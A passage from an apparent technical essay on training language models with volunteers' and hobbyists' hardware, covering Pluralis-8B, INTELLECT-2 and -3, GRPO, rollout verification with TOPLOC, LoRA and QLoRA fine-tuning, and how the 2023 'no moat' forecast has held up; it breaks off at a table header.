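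Nodes stayed for roughly three days on average, with 669 joins filling 60 places over about 34 days (each return counts as a new join). Around step 40,000, a large group of nodes left at once. Training became slightly worse but recovered within a few thousand steps, which is reassuring for anyone planning a run with volunteers.

### How much of Pluralis-8B came from home computers

Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' hardware as mostly consumer graphics cards, but that depends on what counts as a consumer card. Of the 330 nodes, 55 percent used Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards. Another 22 percent used the L40S, a data-center card, and the rest used expensive professional workstation cards.

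The share of online nodes with one of the two gaming cards also fell, from about 49 percent in late May to about 40 percent by late June. By then, the L40S had become the most common card, at 35 percent, and another 23 percent of nodes had the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with more memory.

The machines around these cards don't look like ordinary gaming PCs either. The median node had 504 GB of main memory, compared with 16 to 64 GB in a typical gaming PC. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second, and the fastest node reached 7.7 gigabits per second. Many contributors, including some with gaming cards, were probably renting servers or using machines at work. Avraham and colleagues don't say how many nodes were in people's homes, but they mention a cloud provider's outage as a possible reason for the sudden departures around step 40,000.

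Gaming cards probably did a smaller share of the work than their share of the nodes. Nodes with an L40S processed an average of 108 passages per minute, more than any other type, even though the RTX PRO 6000 is rated as faster. Half of the nodes with the shortest network delays had an L40S, while nearly all of those with the longest delays had consumer cards. Nodes with long delays processed 58 passages per minute, compared with 98 for those with short delays. The effects of hardware and delay are hard to separate here, but both put the typical home user at a disadvantage. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no clear difference.

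Then there are Pluralis's own machines. Besides the 30 percent of the network's rated speed in the first and last stages, the company had 4 of the 15 or so nodes in each middle stage, which brings its share to about half:

| | Quadrillion FLOP per second (rated) |
| --- | --- |
| First and last stages, all Pluralis | 12.1 |
| Pluralis's 20 nodes in the middle stages (estimate) | 7.4 to 10.1 |
| All contributors (estimate) | 17.6 to 20.3 |
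| Whole network | 39.7 |

The lower estimate for Pluralis assumes that the nodes in the middle stages were as fast as its average node, and the higher estimate assumes that they were as fast as the nodes in the first and last stages. The contributors' combined rated speed was about that of 18 to 20 H100s, or two and a half data-center servers.

The cap kept this number low, so it is a poor measure of how many people would have helped. As a rough upper estimate, if all 612 clients had joined at once with as many nodes on average as the admitted ones, there would have been about 970 nodes, equivalent on paper to about 320 H100s. Open Athena's run needs around 800 H100s, and those reach higher utilization than the pooled nodes would.

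### What Pluralis-8B achieved

Training Pluralis-8B took 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. About 22 H100s at 40 percent utilization could have done that in the same 40 days. At that run's average pace, Open Athena's pre-training would take nearly nine years.

Pluralis's most impressive result is probably its efficiency. The network processed 4.2 tokens of text for every trillion FLOP of rated capacity, which is 63 percent of the figure for training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on a conventional H100 cluster. A network like this therefore needs about 1.6 times as much rated hardware to process text at the same speed, a modest penalty for using machines scattered around the world.

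The average covers stages with very different utilization, 36 to 39 percent in those Pluralis ran alone and only 19 to 22 percent in those with contributors. Part of this gap was deliberate, because Pluralis kept more nodes in the middle stages than it needed so that departures wouldn't slow the run. A network made up entirely of contributors might well be less efficient overall, but it could also balance its stages differently.

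The 63 percent also measures only how quickly the network processed text, not any harm to the model from compressing the signals between stages. Avraham and colleagues' reference run on a conventional cluster can't reveal that harm either, because it used the same compression. The reference run's loss was only slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's, which suggests that unreliable machines did little damage, but it covered just the first 27,000 steps, less than half of the full run.

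Avraham and colleagues judge Pluralis-8B by its training loss, 2.41, and say they weren't trying to make a state-of-the-art model. Two details suggest that it would do poorly against current models of its size. It trained on 500 billion tokens, a quarter as many as Llama 2 7B in 2023. Its training run also ended after 60,000 steps, although Pluralis had set the learning rate schedule for 154,900, enough for one pass through its 1.3-trillion-token dataset. Developers usually make the updates much smaller toward the end of training, which often improves a model noticeably, but Pluralis-8B's updates were still more than half their maximum size when the run ended.

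Pluralis has published Agora's code, so other groups could run a similar network if they replaced the parts that the company ran itself.

### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT, a volunteer project that began in 2026, is closer to what many people imagine when they hear about hobbyists training AI together. It plans to have individuals download a program and contribute their computers to training one open model.

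CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* introduces the project's first model, which starts with random weights and can't produce coherent text until volunteers have trained it. The page gives the model's size as about 502 million parameters in one place and 657,787,392 in another. The larger number is correct for the design the page describes, which has about 233 million parameters (151,669 × 1,536) in the table of word vectors, about 17.7 million in each of the 24 layers, and some small adjustment values. These add up to exactly 657,787,392. The smaller number matches the file sizes on the page, so it may come from an earlier version of the model.

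A model this small avoids many of the problems that Pluralis had to solve. At 16 bytes per parameter, training takes about 10.5 GB of memory, so the whole model fits on many gaming cards and doesn't have to be split into stages. But a model this small could also be trained by one person alone. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a day and a half and an RTX 4090 in nine or ten days.

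Volunteers could use their combined computing power to train on much more text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model about the same size as Crowd-v1 that is already available for free, on 36 trillion tokens. Training Crowd-v1 on as much text would take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, and with nothing lost to slow connections, CrowdGPT would need about 800 RTX 4090s running nonstop for a month.

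## Spreading reinforcement learning and data generation over many computers

After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect turned from pre-training to reinforcement learning, where most of the work is producing rollouts, the model's scored attempts at tasks. Rollouts don't depend on one another, like the games that volunteers' computers played for Leela Chess Zero. In mathematics and programming, software can often score them with almost no computation. At 4 bytes per token, a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes up only 40 kilobytes, which a typical home connection can upload in about 5 milliseconds.

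Producing rollouts takes more chip-hours than training on them, as Epoch AI explains, even though generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6. During generation, the model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again at each step, so it spends much of its time waiting. Developers also discard many rollouts that would teach the model nothing, so they generate more tokens than they train on.

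### One round of GRPO

The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1. The model makes G attempts at the same problem, and software gives each one a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The "advantage" of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

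Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the first attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would give 1.73 and −0.58.) Training then makes every token in the first attempt more likely and every token in the others less likely. Because the reward doesn't show which steps in the correct attempt mattered, training also reinforces the irrelevant ones, and their effects average out only over many problems.

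For each token, the update tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability before the update, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, set ε to 0.2. If a token in the correct attempt had a probability of 0.20, the formula encourages training to raise it to 0.24 but no further, so a single batch can't change the model too much.

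The formula has no such limit when a token from a failed attempt becomes much more likely. If its probability rose 100-fold, it would contribute 100 × −0.25 = −25 and could cause a huge, destabilizing update. Jaghouar and colleagues capped ρ at 4 in this case, which limits the contribution to −1. Training then became much more stable.

If all the attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of math problems, its rewards barely improved until they removed the problems that were too easy or too hard, after which rewards improved significantly. During the main runs, the team also kept generating rollouts until it had a full batch of problems with mixed results.

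### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

In the simplest arrangement, the machines that generate rollouts stop while the trainer updates the model and sends out the new weights. Over the internet, they would spend much of their time idle. In asynchronous training, they keep generating with the weights they have, so their rollouts come from a model that is one or more updates behind.

In INTELLECT-2's main run, sending out the new weights took 14 minutes on average, and the generating machines needed another 29 minutes to produce enough verified rollouts for a batch. This total of 43 minutes was about twice the 21 minutes or so that one round of training took. The rollouts were therefore about two rounds old when the trainer used them, and its chips were rarely idle.

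Old rollouts could make training worse, because they show what an earlier version of the model did well or badly. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards rose just as quickly with rollouts up to four rounds old as with fresh ones. That model was small and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, but Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) later accepted rollouts up to eight updates old in *INTELLECT-3*. They ignored any token whose probability under the model being trained was less than half, or more than five times, its probability when it was generated.

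Churn also does little harm. If a machine disappears, the project loses only that machine's unfinished rollouts. A new machine can start as soon as it has the current weights, without the seven-hour warm-up that Pluralis's pipeline required.

### INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute machines to generate rollouts, or attempts at solving problems, for a set of 285,000 math and programming problems. A cluster that Prime Intellect trusted did the training. Each round used 16 attempts at each of 256 problems.

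Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, lists four RTX 3090 gaming cards as enough to take part. The cards have 96 GB of memory in total, and the model's weights take up 62 GB. A home computer with four of these cards is expensive, but a few enthusiasts own one. Prime Intellect also planned to give slower machines problems with a shorter limit on reasoning, so they would finish at about the same time as the faster ones.

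Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in INTELLECT-2, which it described in December 2025 as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run so far. Probably far fewer people took part. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or username, though the list may be incomplete and at least one username appears to belong to a member of their own team. Some contributors had full servers of H100s.

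Generation used between 4 and 4.5 times as much compute as training, so the scattered machines supplied roughly 80 percent of the total. The effect on the model was small:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
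| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra problem solved. The model also didn't learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the project's goals. Its rewards on the training problems did rise significantly, so the training system worked. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small benchmark gains to the starting model, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. That is plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to improve open-weight models this way, since companies now do a lot of this training before release.

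### Generating datasets

Scattered machines can also generate data when no training is happening. A strong model writes solutions to many problems, software or another model checks them, and developers use the good ones for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The strong model's weights don't change during generation, so each machine downloads them only once.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) describes two million responses that DeepSeek-R1 generated on contributors' servers, each with eight H200s (H100s with more memory). About 900,000 passed the checks and went into a dataset for fine-tuning. A model with 7 billion parameters reasoned much better after training on this dataset, and mostly did better than models trained on smaller datasets of this kind.

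Prime Intellect puts the contributed compute at 60,000 exaFLOP, or 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is as much as INTELLECT-1's whole pre-training. The useful arithmetic must have been far less. R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so even if all two million responses had reached the 12,000-token limit, the total would be

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁶) × 12,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 3 percent of the stated figure. Prime Intellect probably counted what the machines could have done at full speed. Totals for generation and pre-training are therefore hard to compare.

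SYNTHETIC-2 produced four million responses in the summer of 2025. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 graphics cards and data-center chips joined within three days, but 736 of them were in servers with eight H100s or H200s each. Even if all the others had been RTX 4090 gaming cards, those servers would have accounted for about 90 percent of the network's rated speed. Contributors also didn't have to own their hardware. In its launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), Prime Intellect invited them to rent chips from the company and donate the time.

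A more hobbyist-friendly project is RL Swarm, which the startup Gensyn launched in 2025. Each participant trains a separate small model and shares its rollouts, rather than its weights or gradients, with the others. Gensyn's paper *Sharing is Caring* (2025) reported that this raised small models' total reward by up to 94 percent compared with training alone. Thousands of nodes joined a public demonstration. Sharing text suits home connections very well, but the method produces many small models and doesn't combine them into a strong one.

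### Checking that a stranger ran the right model

A contributor might secretly run a smaller model to get credit for more rollouts than their hardware could otherwise produce. Prime Intellect guards against this with TOPLOC, which checks a rollout without generating it again.

As a model writes, its last layer produces a long vector of numbers for each token. These vectors would be very hard to guess without running the model. The contributor's machine sends a compact "fingerprint" of them for every 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors themselves would take up

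32 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 262 kilobytes

while the fingerprint described by Ong and Di Ferrante, in *TOPLOC*, needs only 258 bytes. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the results. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because the validator already has all the tokens and can process them together.

TOPLOC's fingerprints tolerate rounding differences between chips, as SETI@home's checks did. An ordinary checksum wouldn't work, because any difference in its input changes it completely. Validators can also check a random sample of the rollouts. Contributors don't know which rollouts the validators will choose, and a contributor caught cheating has to leave the network.

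A cheater could still have a small model write the text and then run it through the large model once to get the right fingerprint. Such a text would contain many tokens to which the large model assigns a low probability, so INTELLECT-2's validators checked for this. They also rejected rollouts that stopped at an implausible point, and assigned problems by a fixed formula so that nobody could pick the easy ones.

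Prime Intellect later acknowledged that the original TOPLOC couldn't detect some changes in how a machine chose its tokens. The second version lets a validator reproduce the random numbers used for those choices. In SYNTHETIC-2, checking a response took about a twenty-fifth as much computing as generating it again. Prime Intellect reports 37 wrongful rejections among four million responses, but doesn't report how many dishonest responses got through.

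*DiFR* (2025) describes another way to check generated text. It also requires the validator to have the weights and, for ordinary random sampling, to know the random seeds. An organizer who distributes an open-weight model along with the software can easily meet both conditions. Checking the text would not catch false scores, however. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines also ran the programs the model wrote and reported the scores. The organizers checked that the scores were within the allowed range, but a false score of 1 would pass. A validator would have to rerun the tests to catch it.

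### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

In July 2025, Prime Intellect said its next step was another distributed reinforcement learning run and named INTELLECT-3 as a goal. The company released INTELLECT-3 in November, after training it for two months on a single cluster of 512 H200s.

INTELLECT-3 was much more impressive than INTELLECT-2. The company started from a base model by the Chinese company Z.ai, with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, then fine-tuned it and trained it with reinforcement learning. Z.ai had made its own finished model, GLM-4.5-Air, from the same base, and INTELLECT-3 beat it on all six benchmarks that Senghaas and colleagues reported. It scored 88.0 against 82.0 on AIME 2025 and 69.3 against 61.5 on LiveCodeBench. Some of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, which used many solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Still, the result shows that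 a fairly small company can sometimes get more out of an open base model than its developer did, at least with 512 data-center chips.

Neither Senghaas and colleagues nor Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* gives a reason for using one cluster. The training software was still asynchronous, which the company considers essential for long tasks even within a data center, so it had kept the part of the design that suits the internet. No post title on Prime Intellect's blog from then until June 2026 announces another distributed run. In a funding statement published by Intel Capital, the company said it was scaling to "ever-larger compute clusters". Prime Intellect would have been among the first to know if scattered machines were clearly cheaper or faster, so its move to a single cluster suggests that they weren't.

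*ECHO-2* (2026) describes a system with one central learner and many scattered generating machines, which pass new versions of the model to one another. The learner rejects rollouts older than a set age. *AuroraRL* (2026) addresses the overhead of sending out weights, mainly for universities and startups that rent their chips. Both are useful engineering advances, but neither involves large numbers of home computers.

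### Weights, memory and long tasks

The most obvious difficulty for home users is downloading new weights. INTELLECT-2's relay servers delivered 62 GB to each node at an average of 590 megabits per second. On a 200-megabit-per-second home connection, the download would take 41 minutes, or about two rounds of training, and the node would need a newer version by the time it finished. At the same speed, downloading a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take seven and a half hours.

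*AuroraRL* sends only the changes to the weights. This could work well because, by a rough estimate, few stored weights change in each round. INTELLECT-2's learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷, and each round had eight updates, so a typical weight would move by at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The generating machines store weights as 16-bit numbers, which are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart near 0.02, so only around one weight in 50 would change to a new stored value. Weights nearer zero would change more often, but a node might still need just a few gigabytes per round instead of 62.

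Memory is a smaller problem than in pre-training, though still a serious one. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would fill 28 gaming cards with 24 GB each, compared with almost 450 for training it. Volunteers could split the layers among their machines, as Petals does. Petals is slow for someone waiting for an answer, but a project generating rollouts can send many through the chain of machines at once. For a model like QwQ-32B, each machine would send the next about 82,000 bits per token, so a home connection could handle around 700 tokens per second.

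Prime Intellect described this kind of splitting as a way for gaming cards to help run R1. But the example deployment it published for SYNTHETIC-2 uses either one server with eight H200s or two servers with eight A100s or H100s. Gaming cards are much better suited to the smaller models that the project used to estimate each problem's difficulty.

Long agent tasks may be the hardest to run on volunteers' home computers. In INTELLECT-3's software engineering tasks, the model had up to 200 turns to find and fix a fault in a real project, and the system then ran the project's tests. Prime Intellect prepared more than 20,000 software images for these tasks and built a service to run thousands of isolated environments at once. Volunteers would have to download such images and run AI-written code on their own computers, or rely on the organizer's servers for that part.

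Slow machines would also struggle to finish rollouts in time. INTELLECT-3 made an update about every 25 minutes, so its limit of eight updates per rollout allowed each one just over three hours. At Petals' top speed of 6 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model, a rollout of the maximum 65,536 tokens would take three hours, leaving almost no time to run tests. Organizers could accept older rollouts, but nobody has shown how old they can be before training suffers.

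### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or just makes it better at using what it learned in pre-training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt. But when both had many attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems at least once. These results suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and may make its answers less varied.

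GRPO's arithmetic gives some support to this view. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which is 15 percent when p is 1 percent, but only 0.16 percent when p is 0.01 percent. Problems far beyond the model almost never produce anything to learn from.

The arithmetic applies to one problem at one point in training, though. If training on easier problems raises p for harder ones, the model can work its way up to them. Leela Chess Zero did this starting from random play, although it had the advantage that even games between terrible players usually have a winner. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

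A more controlled experiment helps reconcile these results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), used artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what the model had already been trained on. Reinforcement learning added real ability when pre-training had left room for improvement and the tasks were difficult but within reach. The pessimistic view therefore seems about right for short runs on familiar problems, and too pessimistic for long runs on well-chosen ones.

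Useful gains are possible even if the pessimistic view is right. For most people, a model that solves a problem nine times in ten is far more useful than one that solves it once in a hundred attempts. Volunteers could also help with harder problems by supplying more attempts. If the success rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of getting at least one correct answer rises from 1.6 percent with 16 attempts to 63 percent with 1,000. But volunteers would need problems that the model's developer hadn't already used up, and a reliable way to score the answers.

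## What hobbyist fine-tuning has added to open models

People can also improve a released model without pooling hardware. They collect a few thousand examples of the behavior they want, fine-tune the model on a home computer and upload the result for others to use. This is the easiest kind of training for one person to do among those that might help open-weight models.

### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it needs as much memory per parameter as pre-training. At 16 bytes each, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

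W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the "rank", is a small number. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 and a rank of 16, the numbers of weights to train are

full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million

LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) ≈ 131,000

which is 128 times fewer. In exchange, BA can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. That seems to be enough for many purposes. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice, even though its matrices are 12,288 wide.

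B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ once and run the model at its normal speed, or keep the adapter as a separate file. With a rank of 4 and adapters on two matrices per layer, GPT-3's adapter has about 19 million weights and takes up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the whole model. This makes adapters easy to share with people who already have the model.

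LoRA still has to hold the frozen weights in memory, and at 16 bits each they are too large for a gaming card in all but the smaller models. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reduced them to 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 levels, and a model's weights roughly follow a bell curve, so QLoRA places the levels close together near zero, where most weights are. Each block of 64 weights also has a scaling constant, which QLoRA compresses in turn. The total comes to about 4.13 bits per weight, or

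65 billion × 4.13 bits ≈ 34 GB

for the largest LLaMA model. The card expands each matrix to 16 bits just before using it, and gradients pass through the frozen weights to the adapters, which stay at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB professional card in 24 hours, where ordinary methods would have needed over 780 GB. A 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on one 24 GB gaming card. They found no loss of quality compared with 16-bit fine-tuning, as long as every layer had adapters.

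### What gaming cards can train

Newer software can even train all of a model's weights on a gaming card. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) keeps as few as two layers on the card at a time and moves the rest between the card and the computer's main memory. It also recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, and does most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers. The table combines figures from *LLMQ* with two results for QLoRA.

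| Hardware | Largest model | What it trains | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti | 7 billion | All weights | 1,400 |
| One 24 GB RTX 4090 | 14 billion | All weights | 2,000 |
| One 24 GB card | 33 billion | Adapters | – |
| Two 24 GB cards | 70 billion | Adapters | – |
| Four RTX 4090s | 32 billion | All weights | 3,400 |

The research company Answer.AI achieved the two-card result by splitting the compressed weights between the cards, as Willison (2024) notes in *You can now train a 70b language model at home*. For full training, main memory can be the tighter limit. The 7-billion-parameter model needs about 54 GB of main memory, near the top of what gaming computers have.

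A 14-billion-parameter model is about nine times as large as the largest that fits when everything stays on the gaming card. At 2,000 tokens per second, fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes less than an hour and a half, but pre-training it on a trillion tokens would take about 16 years. The strongest open-weight models are too large for hobbyists to fine-tune, even with adapters. At QLoRA's 4.13 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights alone would fill 15 gaming cards.

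### The 2023 forecast

Fine-tuning was so cheap in 2023 that some people expected hobbyists and academics to soon overtake the large laboratories. Meta announced its LLaMA models on February 24 and gave the weights only to selected researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. The models were capable for their size but had not been trained to follow instructions.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples for less than $600. In a preliminary evaluation, the resulting model behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The programmer Eric Wang then repeated the training with LoRA in a few hours on one RTX 4090. Another university group made Vicuna for about $300, using ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. When its developers had GPT-4 compare the two models' answers, Vicuna reached about 90 percent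 of ChatGPT's quality.

In an internal memo that April, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting competitive advantage. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) later identified Sernau as the memo's author.

Sernau argued that improvements would accumulate. One person could add instruction-following to a model, another could add dialogue, and a third could add tool use, at around $100 each. This is mathematically possible because the sum of many low-rank changes can have a high rank. For example, 256 adapters of rank 16 could together produce any change to a 4,096-wide matrix. Someone who trained a new model from scratch would lose all these additions, so Sernau expected small models that people could improve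 quickly to beat giant ones that took months to build. He also doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He wrote that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models unless the company changed its approach.

### Style without ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models like Alpaca and Vicuna were as good as they looked. Co-author Xinyang Geng had also worked on Koala, a model that Sernau cited as evidence that people could hardly tell open models from ChatGPT.

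Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The data included about 50,000 conversations from the website that Vicuna's developers had used. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated around 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

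On tests with definite answers, the imitation models did no better than the original LLaMA, and sometimes did worse. These tests included MMLU, factual questions about Wikipedia topics, and programming problems. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. The imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organized answers, and the crowd workers often missed the errors in them. In one example, a model compared two machine-learning methods in much the same style as ChatGPT, with a short introduction and a list of differences, but got the comparison completely wrong.

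Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in the Wikipedia test, and a model trained only on these came close to ChatGPT's score on that test. The study is therefore strong evidence that training on a small dataset can't copy a model's general ability, and some evidence that imitation can copy a specific skill. It doesn't rule out that better data would give better results, since ChatGPT's answers in 2023 contained little of the long step-by-step reasoning that later fine-tuning projects copied.

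### How the forecast has held up

Sernau was right that open-weight models would stay close to closed ones, which they trail by only three or four months in 2026. He also correctly expected small models and carefully chosen data to become very important. But companies have produced the strongest open-weight models by pre-training large new models from scratch, which he called the hard path.

The improvements didn't accumulate as he expected because people kept changing base models. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's Llama was the starting point for 44 percent of new fine-tunes and other adaptations in August 2024, but only 11 percent in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. An adapter for Llama is useless on Qwen because it consists of corrections to Llama's weights. Hobbyists can reuse their datasets and software, but they have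 to repeat the training. When a company releases a much better base model, starting again is usually worth it.

Sernau also thought Meta would benefit most, since so many people were improving its model for free. This was sensible, but Meta lost that position within three years. Customers still pay for closed models. Research cited by Longpre and colleagues attributes 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue to them, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy.

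### Fine-tunes on Hugging Face

Much of the activity on Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, consists of converting models to other formats. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces how 1.86 million models descend from one another. One family begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives across five generations. Of the 18 that come directly from IBM's model, 13 are compressed copies and 5 are fine-tunes.

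By Longpre and colleagues' count, individual users' share of all model downloads rose from 17 percent in the period up to 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69 to 37 percent. But these figures include repackaged models, and three groups that mainly repackage models accounted for more than 22 percent of downloads of recent models. Compressed models made up 12 percent of downloads in 2025, compared with 9 percent for models that used LoRA or similar methods and about 1 percent for merged models, which combine the weights of several others.

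Very few of the uploads attract users. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of models get 15 downloads a month or fewer. It also reports that 0.0015 percent of models account for 95 percent of downloads, but that looks too extreme. It would mean about 30 models out of two million, whereas Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 of the most popular models accounted for only half of downloads. The two groups counted differently, but probably not differently enough to explain the gap.

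To find out whether people were overlooking good models, Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 models from four families on 2,500 questions about science, programming, mathematics and other subjects. The table compares each family's popular version with its best little-known fine-tune.

| Family | Popular version | Best little-known fine-tune | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 69.6 | +14.0 |
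| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 74.7 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6 | 73.2 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3 | 79.1 | +0.8 |

Gains on single subjects were larger. The best Llama fine-tune for grade-school math scored 96.0 percent, up from 83.2, and the best Mistral one raised its family's score from 40.6 to 80.7. Individuals and small groups can therefore improve on a company's release.

But the overall gain shrinks as the starting model gets better, and the smallest gains may not be real. A score of 78 percent on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the best of several hundred Qwen fine-tunes could score 0.8 points higher partly by luck. Some developers may also have trained on problems very similar to the test questions. Typical fine-tunes are much worse than the official versions. A random model from the Llama family scored 60 percent on average, and Kahana and colleagues describe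 most uploads as poor or broken.

More than 90 percent of the good models had no documentation of what they were good at. Kahana and colleagues' search method finds such models by giving every model the same few questions, then testing the best 100 further. Using an average of 50 questions per model, it usually found one of the top three models in a family. Volunteers could easily divide up this testing, as Stockfish's supporters do with test games, and it might help ordinary users more than another thousand fine-tunes would.

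### Why image models were different

Hobbyists had much more influence on image generation. When the weights of Stable Diffusion became public in 2022, people began making adapters for particular artists' styles, characters and objects, and sharing them in large online collections. Image generators of this type rose from less than 1 percent of Hugging Face downloads to about 20 percent in a year. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 also grew, from 20 percent to over half. The pattern has continued with newer models. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, has more direct derivatives, counting all types, than any other model in Laufer and colleagues' data.

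Sernau saw this as a preview of what would happen with language models. Stable Diffusion had gained marketplaces, user interfaces and links to other software that OpenAI's closed image generator, DALL-E, lacked. But image models were easier for hobbyists to improve. The original Stable Diffusion had only about a billion parameters, so people could run and adapt it on ordinary gaming cards. People making adapters could also see right away whether they worked, while the crowd workers who judged imitations of ChatGPT often couldn't tell that an answer was wrong.

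People also want different things from image models and language models. Someone may want pictures in a certain anime style, and a few dozen examples may be enough to teach an image model that style. Thousands of adapters for different tastes make the collection more useful, even if none of them improves the base model in general. A language model's users mostly want correct answers and working programs, and a small adapter can't supply knowledge or reasoning ability that the base model lacks. Even in image generation, hobbyists have depended on companies and research groups to train the base models.

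### Cheap reasoning models

Two years after Alpaca, fine-tuning on a tiny dataset produced a more substantial gain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that could do mathematics but didn't write long chains of reasoning. They collected 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. Then they removed questions Qwen could already solve and selected 1,000 that covered 50 fields and tended to need long reasoning.

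Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's rated speed, so four of them might finish the same training in about ten hours. Collecting and filtering the data took additional computation, mostly to run other companies' models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA-Diamond |
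| --- | --- | --- | --- |
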